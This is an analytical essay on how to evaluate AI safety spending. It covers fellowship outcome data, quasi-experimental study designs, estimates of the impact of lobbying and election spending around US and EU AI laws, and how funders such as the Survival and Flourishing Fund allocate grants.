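Because many MATS alumni did not answer the 2024 survey, the share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. The 2025 survey is even harder to interpret, partly because MATS describes its respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Also, MATS's table puts the share at AI safety organisations between 83% and 100% for every cohort, while the text beside it gives "50–80%+".

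MATS also advertises that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its fuller version of the claim covers only people who graduated before 2025. Recent cohorts are much larger and entered a more crowded job market, so the 80% may not hold for them.

BlueDot now advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. If all the alumni had completed a course, 25% would be 2,500 people, more than twice the 1,100 full-time workers that McAleese counted in the whole field. Either the definition of an impactful role is very broad or far fewer than 10,000 people finished. As Thomas-Walters points out, BlueDot doesn't publish its definition or how many graduates the 25% is based on.

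ARENA surveys all participants, but it does so on the last day of the course, when it is too early to know who will get a job. The survey measures learning best. In the latest cohort, participants' average rating of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and for reinforcement learning it rose from 3.0 to 6.0. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average. At face value, the course saved each of them 4.6 weeks, or a little over two working years across the cohort. One participant thought this missed the main benefit, because they would never have done the studying without the structure of a course.

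### People who were already on their way

All six ARENA participants with safety jobs had accepted them before the course began, and eight of the 26 participants had already done safety work or research. A before-and-after comparison that counted those jobs would have wrongly attributed them to the course. The same problem affects evaluations across the field, because people apply to safety programmes when they are already thinking about a safety career, and the programmes then pick the applicants most likely to succeed.

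*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that many would have entered the field without the programme. It is some evidence for that, but someone willing to work unpaid to get a good mentor may have had no other way to get one.

Holton and Yagudin met the same difficulty when they assessed AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online research programme. The camp paid Arb Research, the consultancy where they work, for the assessment, and Arb's directors are camp alumni. Even so, Holton and Yagudin warned that the camp draws people who are already interested, so those who seem to have made a leap into the field "may not have needed AISC". According to Thomas-Walters, the camp is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd, who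 co-leads MATS, thinks the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had less reason to.

BlueDot's figures show how much selection affects the cost per career change. *2022 AI alignment course* reports that its 2022 course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total.

| What counts as a success | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Any student working on AI safety two years later | 123 | £1,200 |
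| Those who weren't doing so before the course | 105 | £1,400 |
| Those who BlueDot thinks would not be doing so otherwise | 20 | £7,500 |
| The same, if someone equally good would have filled half of their posts | 10 | £15,000 |

The half in the last row is an assumption, since BlueDot has no data on who else applied for those jobs. BlueDot estimated the 20 from students' original career plans and later survey answers. It also says the course sped up the careers of the other 85. If each started six months sooner, they gained about 42 working years in total. The 20 would contribute 100 working years if each stayed for five years, so acceleration could be a large part of the benefit.

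Even £15,000 is low by the standards of earlier estimates. At Stein-Perlman's rate, a donor would have to spend about $280,000 to avert as much risk as Hazem's student does. BlueDot's course cost roughly $200,000, so on these figures it justified its cost if it produced one researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field.

More expensive programmes have to achieve more to justify their cost. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power. A cohort of 120 therefore costs $3.2 million before housing, offices and staff, and justifying that takes about 12 extra careers like the student's. One exceptional graduate could also be enough. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. But if only four of the 120 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and none founded anything, the money would have done more good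 elsewhere.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Almost every programme already has the data for a better test, because it scores its applicants, admits those above some line and keeps everyone's contact details. The test, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares the later careers of applicants just above the line with those of applicants just below it. Those just above are probably no better than those just below, so a difference in their careers is likely to come from the programme.

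Suppose the cutoff for admission is 70 points. Eighteen months later, 60% of the fellows who scored 70 to 72 work in AI safety, compared with 45% of the rejected applicants who scored 68 to 70. The programme's effect on people near the cutoff is then 15 percentage points, even if 80% of all its fellows work in AI safety. Thomas-Walters suggests looking up outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. Applicants would first have to consent to this use of their scores, or the programme would need another legal basis for it.

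Scores near the cutoff seem to be mostly noise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior researchers and found that the two strongest had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who work in AI safety, a study needs about 390 people in each group. ARENA would take 15 cohorts to train that many, even if every participant were near the admissions cutoff. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 per group. Small programmes would therefore have to pool their applicants, and a null result from any one programme would be weak evidence that the programme doesn't work.

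Rejected applicants also reapply. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If a quarter of the applicants who narrowly miss out get in later, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as 15. MATS is also harder to study because each mentor ranks their own applicants, which creates dozens of cutoffs with a few people near each.

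A staff member at ML4Good, which runs short training camps, raised a different objection in the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit. In a typical group of 15, they expect the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true. The comparison can help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it is a poor guide to whether the programme should exist.

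A lottery would give cleaner evidence. A programme with 20 places left and 40 candidates it can barely distinguish would tell everyone about the lottery beforehand, draw names at random, and then follow all 40. One commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had reached the draw. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that AGI may be only a few years away, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but they are much weaker against drawing lots between two applicants whom a mentor rates equally, and they don't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already turned down. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries on fellows' papers, and the same searches for papers would work for applicants who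 narrowly missed a place.

No AI safety programme in the audit has used any of these designs. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Science funders have gone further. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch study, used a funding cut-off to compare postdoctoral researchers who won a grant with those who didn't. The rejected applicants were just as likely to stay in academia, so counting the winners' academic careers as successes would have credited the grant with an outcome that was equally common without it. However, the Dutch postdocs already worked in academia, and a software engineer who is new to AI safety may need more help.

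### Jobs, AI companies and mentors

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would show only whether the programme changed their careers. If a graduate takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, the field gains only that other person's availability. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to measuring this. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone 80,000 Hours had suggested and the employer wasn't otherwise considering. A programme could get similar evidence by asking each employer who else was in the final round and what it would have done without the graduate.

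Some benefits of fellowships help graduates more than they help the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with providing a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV mainly helps one applicant beat another, but a trusted reference helps the field more because it saves employers time and may prevent a bad hire.

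The shortage of jobs is a growing problem. Zurek expects at least 2,000 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, but at McAleese's growth rates the field adds only about 280 posts a year. Some of these graduates already have jobs, and others will replace people who leave. But most can't fill new posts, and each additional graduate is more likely to displace another.

Many graduates go to AI companies, where their effect depends on the team they join. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that, by September 2024, three alumni had described work that MATS classed as capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two combined it with alignment work. Suppose 10,000 people do the research that advances the leading models. One more would speed it up by at most 0.01%, or about 50 minutes a year. If each day of speed-up adds 27 microdooms of risk, that person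 adds at most about 1 microdoom a year, roughly what an average safety researcher averts. A few such graduates would therefore offset little of the benefit from dozens of safety researchers, and any who would have joined a pretraining team anyway add no extra risk. But a programme that sent half its graduates into capabilities work could cancel out its own benefit, so alumni surveys should report each person's team as well as their employer.

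Where mentors are scarcer than juniors, a programme also takes up valuable mentor time that doesn't appear in its budget. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If each mentor gives four hours a week for 12 weeks, a cohort takes up 4,800 hours, or about 2.4 working years of senior researchers' time. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on whether some of the fellows go on to supervise others or just add to the number of people who need supervision.

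## What difference does policy and advocacy work make?

A fellowship can compare its fellows with applicants who just missed out, but a policy campaign has no such comparison. California's legislature voted on its 2024 AI safety bill once, with every supporter and opponent already involved. Estimates of policy impact therefore depend heavily on judgement, although the basic sum is simple:

impact = Δp × e × R − B

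Δp is how much the campaign raises the chance that a policy passes, e is the chance that the government enforces it, and R is the risk the policy removes if enforced. B is the expected harm from opponents' responses, such as persuading Congress to override the law.

Suppose a group spends $2 million lobbying for a state bill that would make AI companies test their models before release. The lobbying raises the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 42%. If passed, the law has a 50% chance of being enforced, and enforcement would remove 500 microdooms of risk. The expected reduction is 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 microdooms. But the campaign also makes Congress one percentage point more likely to override all state AI laws, which would add 200 microdooms, so the expected increase is 0.01 × 200 = 2 microdooms. The net reduction is 3 microdooms, or 1.5 per $1 million, the same as Stein-Perlman's figure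 for extra money given to nonprofits. All these inputs are guesses, and each row below changes one of them.

| Changed guess | Net microdooms averted | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lobbying adds 5 points to the chance of passage | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Lobbying adds 0.5 points | −0.75 | −0.4 |
| The enforced law removes 5,000 microdooms | 48 | 24 |
| The enforced law removes 50 microdooms | −1.5 | −0.8 |
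| The chance of enforcement is 10% | −1 | −0.5 |
| The campaign doesn't affect the chance of an override | 5 | 2.5 |
| The campaign adds 3 points to the chance of an override | −1 | −0.5 |

Four of the seven changes make the campaign harmful, and none of them is far-fetched.

A campaign can also improve a bill without making it more likely to pass. If the group's lawyers strengthened this bill so that it removed 525 microdooms instead of 500, that would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 25 = 5 microdooms, as much as the two-point increase in its chance of passing.

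### How can anyone tell who changed the outcome?

It is hard to isolate one group's effect on policy when dozens may work on the same bill. Opponents also spend more when they see a campaign gaining ground, so an effective campaign can appear to have achieved nothing. A law may take years to affect what companies do, and some successes consist of preventing a policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The outcome had been open until the night before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise that would have kept a shorter version, so the wide margin doesn't show that no single group made a difference. Working out which groups mattered requires evidence about who influenced Blackburn.

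Political scientists study single cases like this with process tracing. They list rival explanations for an outcome, work out what each one implies about meetings, drafts and dates, and check the record. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, a group can't have caused an amendment that was in the draft before the group existed. Other evidence can strongly support an explanation. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a group caused an amendment, then finds the group's own unusual wording in the bill, and that wording is ten times as likely to appear when the group was responsible, the probability rises to 71%. Even if the group did cause the amendment, somebody else might have proposed something similar if the group hadn't.

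Research on lobbying offers little evidence that money reliably buys laws. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, tracked 98 issues in Washington for up to four years and found that policy stayed the same on most of them. Dickens, who reviewed neglected AI safety projects for Rethink Priorities, notes that most factors in the book did not predict which side won. One of the best predictors was how many former government officials a side employed as lobbyists.

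Advocacy can be worth funding even when its effect on policy is small. The economist Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that companies' lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, yet returned more than 130% on average because so much money was at stake. A safety group is in a similar position if a law would remove a lot of risk, although reduced risk is harder to measure afterwards than a company's profits.

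Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, recommend judging advocates over many campaigns instead of by the result of each one. A good group will lose often, and must change its plans when opponents respond. This approach is sensible for tobacco or health care, but AI safety groups may not have time to build a long record.

### California's two bills

Under California's SB 1047, companies that spent over $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued companies that failed to take reasonable care. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Since the bill passed so easily, one more lobbyist in the legislature would not have changed the outcome, but someone able to persuade Newsom could have.

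In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so his stated objection can't be the whole explanation. The biggest difference between the bills is that SB 53 requires less. It makes companies publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but has no general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed it, while several large companies had fought SB 1047. This is consistent with Newsom being unwilling to impose strict rules that much of the industry opposed, but it doesn't show whether lobbying or his own views mattered more.

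The sponsors of SB 1047 may deserve some credit for SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules. The group recommended more transparency in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then rewrote SB 53 to follow its report. Dickens, writing before SB 53 passed, argued that SB 1047's near-success meant a win was not far off. A law did follow, but it was weaker than SB 1047.

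SB 53 may reduce risk only slightly, because the leading companies had published safety frameworks before the law required them to. Its main benefit is that a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework. The size of that benefit depends on how many companies would have done so without the law.

### New York and Brussels

In New York too, the governor was the person who could have changed the outcome. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

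The largest companies already had to comply with California's SB 53, so the counterfactual impact of New York's RAISE Act is mostly the difference between the two laws. For instance, companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York, but normally have 15 days in California. An advocate who claimed credit for everything in the RAISE Act would be double-counting much of SB 53.

For the EU AI Act, the hardest question is who got rules for general-purpose models into it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had none. Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute asked for such rules that year, and by November national governments were discussing draft text on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was released a year later, so politicians' alarm at it can't be the whole explanation. But the 2021 draft largely exempted these systems, so early advocacy wasn't enough on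 its own either. The European Parliament adopted much stricter rules in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known. Perhaps the early advocates gave politicians ideas to develop once the public began to pay attention.

The rules nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct. With one more government on their side, they could have blocked the whole law. Anyone who helped keep the rules during those weeks could have had a large effect, but the negotiations were private, and many people claim to have helped.

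### What did the 2026 election money buy?

Opponents of AI regulation also responded in elections. The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state ones. It is funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports stronger safeguards. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates they see as too friendly to the AI industry.

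Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that by 6 November super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on races and those on the other side had spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker that put the total at $79 million. Donors gave far more than the groups spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic.

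The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a New York Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if Public First's $15 million had won Bores the primary, its effect would have been at most the difference between him and Lasher. The industry may have benefited by frightening other legislators, though Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

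The table shows the general-election results that Gage lists, leaving out the industry's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (supported) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (supported) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (opposed) | 1 of 1 lost | 9 of 9 lost |

Always picking the Democrat, with no knowledge of AI, would have correctly predicted nearly all of these results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate. Cryptocurrency companies' super PACs also helped Public First's one Republican winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, by spending almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so both networks can claim credit for his win.

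Win rates also depend on which races a group enters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Suppose $1 million of advertising shifts the margin by one point, and forecasts of the margin typically miss by six points. If the forecast is a tie, the money has about a 7% chance of changing the winner, compared with about 0.02% if the candidate is forecast to win by 20 points. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

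One point per $1 million may be too high an estimate for a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, and their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. But they found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, argues that super PACs can decide close races and win over the people they help elect, but it didn't test that claim in its report.

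Money may work better on politicians than on voters. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a group asked congressional offices for meetings and told some offices that the people attending were donors. Those offices were several times as likely to send a member of Congress or a senior aide. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence comes from politicians' fear of its money, and that the industry's losses have now weakened that fear. If so, the safety groups' spending could matter even where it didn't change an election result.

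The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer, that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Polling mostly supports this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor, but voters can call many things a major factor. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited corruption and the cost of living.

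Even so, Hashim thinks the result made strong federal AI legislation much more likely, because Democrats have large majorities and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money. He expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would make testing mandatory and require government approval for the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If he is right, the biggest recent change in the odds of a strong law came from a national swing that AI safety donors did little to cause. Those donors can still affect which bill Congress takes up.

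### Do public campaigns work?

There is better evidence on public protest than on private lobbying, because the weather sometimes creates a natural experiment. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party's 2009 rallies with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home, and Republicans later won fewer votes there. Since rain falls regardless of local politics, the larger rallies in dry places probably caused the difference in votes.

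Dickens's review found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, while violent ones may reduce it. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but says he has no direct evidence for this. Congressional aides may also respond differently from crowds.

Local campaigns against data centres were the most successful public campaigns of 2026, winning 40 of 41 ballot measures. Their supporters often cared more about electricity bills than about catastrophe. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. If such bans delayed powerful AI by a month, they would avert about 800 microdooms, at the rate of 27 per day given earlier. Companies could avoid much of the delay by building elsewhere.

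### Why did the Center for AI Policy close?

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for laws strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction, including a licensing system for advanced AI. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. In 2025 its director, Green-Lowe, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that it would have to close within 30 days without new money, and it did close.

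The group's staff could point to three congressional offices that accepted their edits to draft bills and three that quoted the group when announcing bills. But an edit reduces risk only if the bill passes, and a former employee conceded that nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

One large donor told Green-Lowe that it multiplied the good a group's laws would do by how close they had come to passing. This is similar to the formula above, but how close a bill came is a poor measure of Δp, because a popular bill may have been about to pass anyway. Green-Lowe replied that his group's laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Suppose a licensing law would remove one percentage point of risk if enforced, and had a 50% chance of being enforced if passed. If there were no backlash, each $1 million of lobbying would match Stein-Perlman's 1.5 microdooms per $1 million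 by raising the law's chance of passing by only 0.03 percentage points, a change no funder could distinguish from one a tenth the size.

Funders had other reasons for doubt. The group had hired too fast and put some people in unsuitable jobs, and two members of its founding team left early. One funder had heard from third parties that it was a poor use of money. A potential donor argued that when every well-informed funder has declined, outsiders should hesitate, especially since bad advocacy can do harm. This argument is reasonable if the funders decided independently, but if some relied on the same rumours or on each other's refusals, eight refusals may provide little more evidence than one or two.

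Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds. From public profiles, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and only five political experts at the main AI safety funders, and he argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that they need many more people with political experience. His count better supports the claim that funders found lobbying hard to judge than the claim that they were biased against it, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed his group and Open Philanthropy had funded another advocacy organisation. lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars were available for one kind of AI policy group, but that Open Philanthropy had found few good enough "despite years of searching."

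The group's staff said they were building relationships for a critical moment. If Hashim is right, that moment has arrived, about a year and a half after the group closed. Other groups now have far more money to lobby the new Congress, but most of them ask for less than a licensing system.

### Does policy work do more good per dollar than technical research?

Dickens thinks policy and advocacy work makes a difference, partly because a law can make companies adopt safety methods they would otherwise ignore. He reports that efforts to put safety ideas into practice receive less than a tenth as much money as research. He also argues that advocacy can succeed within a few years, whereas much research needs decades. Regulation, he says, is popular with the public even when politicians resist it.

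Neglect is now a weaker argument for AI safety advocacy. A rough estimate from 2025 put spending on direct advocacy at about $20 million a year, and super PACs on the safety and populist side spent more than twice that on the 2026 elections alone. Drafting bills and briefing officials may still be underfunded, because election spending doesn't pay for either.

The main argument against policy work is that it can do serious harm. Dickens accepts that much past advocacy backfired, including early warnings that inspired people to found AI companies. A campaign can also turn safety into a partisan issue. Dickens replies that advocates have to take this risk at some point, and that governments can strengthen a weak law later. But a bad law can be hard to repeal, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggest that the laws most likely to pass are those that require little more than the leading companies already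 do.

Policy work also depends on technical research. A law can't usefully require companies to pass a test for deceptive AI if nobody has a reliable test. The next $1 million probably does more good in lobbying if a reliable test exists but companies ignore it, and in technical research if lawmakers are ready to require a test but researchers can't supply one.

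## How do donors and grantmakers judge AI safety organisations?

A donor choosing between a lobbying group and a research group seldom has reliable figures for either, so somebody has to judge the people and their plans. Funders differ in who makes that judgement, how long the evaluators spend on each grant, and what happens when they disagree.

### Coefficient Giving's investigations

Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and listed 226 AI safety grants in 2025, or about three per person. Staff talk to the organisation and to people who know its work, write an internal case for the grant, and often record the odds that the grantee will reach certain milestones. They can check those forecasts later. Outsiders usually see only a short description of the grant,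 and some grants never appear on the public list.

Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams also set a minimum return. A grant must do at least 1,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns about $50,000 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quotes a staff member who applied this rule to the Jones Act, a law restricting shipping between American ports. By that calculation, Coefficient Giving would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early, which implies that early repeal is worth $170 billion, counted in dollars given to people at that income.

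That calculation is possible because economists can estimate what the law costs. A similar rule for AI safety would need a trustworthy figure for risk averted per dollar. Coefficient Giving's recommendations to outside donors are estimated to be two to five times as good as Good Ventures' last dollar. That estimate doesn't require such a figure, because it only compares grants with one another.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

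The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of several temporary evaluators, called recommenders, through what it calls the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round that recommended $34.3 million. The process has five steps:

1. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supplies the money, chooses the recommenders. He had twelve in 2025.
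2. For each application, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications, vote on which disagreements to talk about next, and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
5. The software lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender's next small sum ($1,000 in an earlier round) goes wherever that person's curves value it most, given what everyone has already allocated. Tallinn can then adjust the results.

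Suppose recommender A values the first dollar given to a testing group at 10 and the first dollar given to a training course at 6. Recommender B values the first dollar given to a policy group at 10 and the first given to the same course at 6. Neither sees any value in funding the other's favourite. The value of each further dollar falls linearly, reaching zero once a project has received $200,000, and each recommender has $80,000 to give. If A gives it all to the testing group, the last dollar is still worth 10 × (1 − 80/200) = 6, as much as the first dollar to the course, so A has no reason to fund the course. The same is true of B, so the course gets nothing although it is the only project both of them value.

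To correct for this, the fund adds a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. In the example, the average values are 6 for the course and 5 for each of the other two projects, so if the simulated recommender also has $80,000, all of it goes to the course. FAR AI, a technical research group, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender in 2025.

With straight-line curves, the size of a grant follows a simple formula:

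grant = M × (1 − c ÷ v)

Here M is the amount beyond which more money has no value, v is the value of the first dollar, and c is the value of the last dollar the recommender gives to any applicant. In a round with many applicants, c hardly depends on any one of them. If v is 10 and c is 6, an applicant who could use $100,000 gets $40,000, and one who persuades the recommender that it could use $200,000 gets $80,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had taken part in four rounds by the time of *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), has accordingly listed asking for a lot of money as one way to get more.

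An applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender, and nobody has a veto. This protects unusual ideas from a cautious majority, but it also favours projects that someone has overestimated. If twelve people's estimates of a project contain independent errors of similar size, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. Such overestimates are especially worrying for projects that could do harm.

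The 2025 round also offered matching pledges, in which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. These made up $9.7 million of the total. The algorithm boosted applicants who chose them, because each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in outside money. A match is therefore not a sign that the fund rated an organisation especially highly.

In 2026 Oliver Habryka opened a version of the process to other donors. *Lightcone Commons* explains its cost-sharing rule, which addresses the crowding-out problem. If donors giving $3 million and $1 million in a round both want to fund a project up to $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000, and neither gains by waiting for the other to go first. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who persuades donors to keep their money earns nothing.

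### Short reviews at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time judges who mainly did research or ran organisations. One judge investigated each application, and the others then scored it from −5 to +5. EA Funds, which housed the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Short reviews made sense for grants of this size, because a three-week investigation would cost much of the grant's value in staff time.

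The Long-Term Future Fund also published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent research. These examples showed donors what additional donations would fund, so they were more useful than a list of the fund's greatest successes.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) attributes the fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and gives this as the reason for the successor fund's new name. It also argues that full-time grantmakers seldom come to understand any area deeply, because they spend too little time doing the work they fund. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, relies on full-time grantmakers.

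### Public reviews

From 2016 to 2021, Ben Hoskin, an investor who posts as Larks, read each year's publications from the main AI safety organisations and compared each organisation's output with its budget. He also compared their savings with their annual spending to see who needed money soonest. He wrote his own choice of charity in a simple cipher so that readers could form a view first. Anyone willing to do the reading could use his method, but it measured average output and missed work that organisations didn't publish.

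Dickens's 2025 review covers 34 areas of work and identifies 77 organisations, which it describes briefly but does not rate. Dickens spent three months on it, gave some topics only an hour, and had no background in policy. The review is most useful for finding out who is doing what. Later that year, he chose PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns, for his own donation and planned to give it $40,000.

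The newest guides are less thoroughly checked. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. But the groups wrote most of the guide's summaries, nobody verified them independently, and Gates founded one of the groups. Mowshowitz's annual guide had compared dozens of nonprofits, but he had no time to update it in 2026, so donors lost a broad comparison at a time when much more money was arriving.

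### Why evaluators disagree about the same organisation

The 2025 S-process had a main track and two smaller ones, one for recommenders focused on freedom and one for those focused on fairness. Grants to the same organisation could differ greatly between tracks.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
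| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $0 | $83,000 | $0 | $0 |

A track's recommenders may have given an organisation zero because they expected somebody else to fund it or had slightly better uses for the money, so a zero doesn't show that they thought it worthless. MIRI's row is particularly hard to interpret because two of the six main-track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run MIRI. Under the rules of an earlier round, people with a conflict of interest could not fund the organisation concerned.

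Outside the S-process, donors disagree about MIRI largely because they view AI risk differently. Dickens considers MIRI one of the best places to give. He doubts that researchers will learn to align superintelligent AI in time and, like MIRI, wants its development halted. In 2024 he built a rough model in which policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while a roughly even chance of solving alignment without government help put research ahead. He had already decided to fund policy, and wrote that he would have changed the model if its results had contradicted that decision. The model is therefore good evidence of what the disagreement depends on, but not of who is right. Good Ventures stopped funding MIRI along with several other groups linked to the rationalist community, so its reasons probably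 went beyond its views of AI risk.

Donors disagree about Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make AI models care more about animals, partly because their values differ. A donor who gives animals little moral weight has little reason to fund it. Even donors who care a lot about animals may disagree about how likely it is that AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. Dickens's case for such work assumes a 20% chance.

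Disagreement about PauseAI US is more about facts than values. Two donors could share Dickens's fears and still disagree about whether small protests win support, because the good evidence he found is about nationwide protests. The funders who turned down the Center for AI Policy also relied partly on factual claims about its staff and management that outsiders could not check. More research could settle disputes like these, but it would do little to settle one about how much animals matter.

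### Ten ways to estimate value

In his work on funding thresholds, Sempere ranks ten ways to estimate a project's value, from randomised trials to scoring rubrics. The most rigorous are the hardest to use, and neither trials nor Shapley values are practical for AI safety. Funders are left with rubrics, comparisons between projects, and explicit guesses, such as Sempere's estimate that divides the field's cost by its total effect.

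With a rubric, evaluators score qualities such as importance and chance of success, then usually add up the points. This is quick and makes evaluators consider the same things, but a project's expected impact depends on the product of those qualities. A project that scores 9 for importance and 1 for chance of success gets 10 points, the same as a project that scores 5 for each, whereas multiplying the scores gives 9 and 25.

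The S-process requires more information than a rubric, because recommenders have to estimate how many times better one grant is than another. People are not very good at this. In Sempere's 2022 experiment, researchers who compared the same grants by two methods often gave ranges that didn't overlap. The S-process software calculates grants to the nearest $1,000 however uncertain these estimates are.

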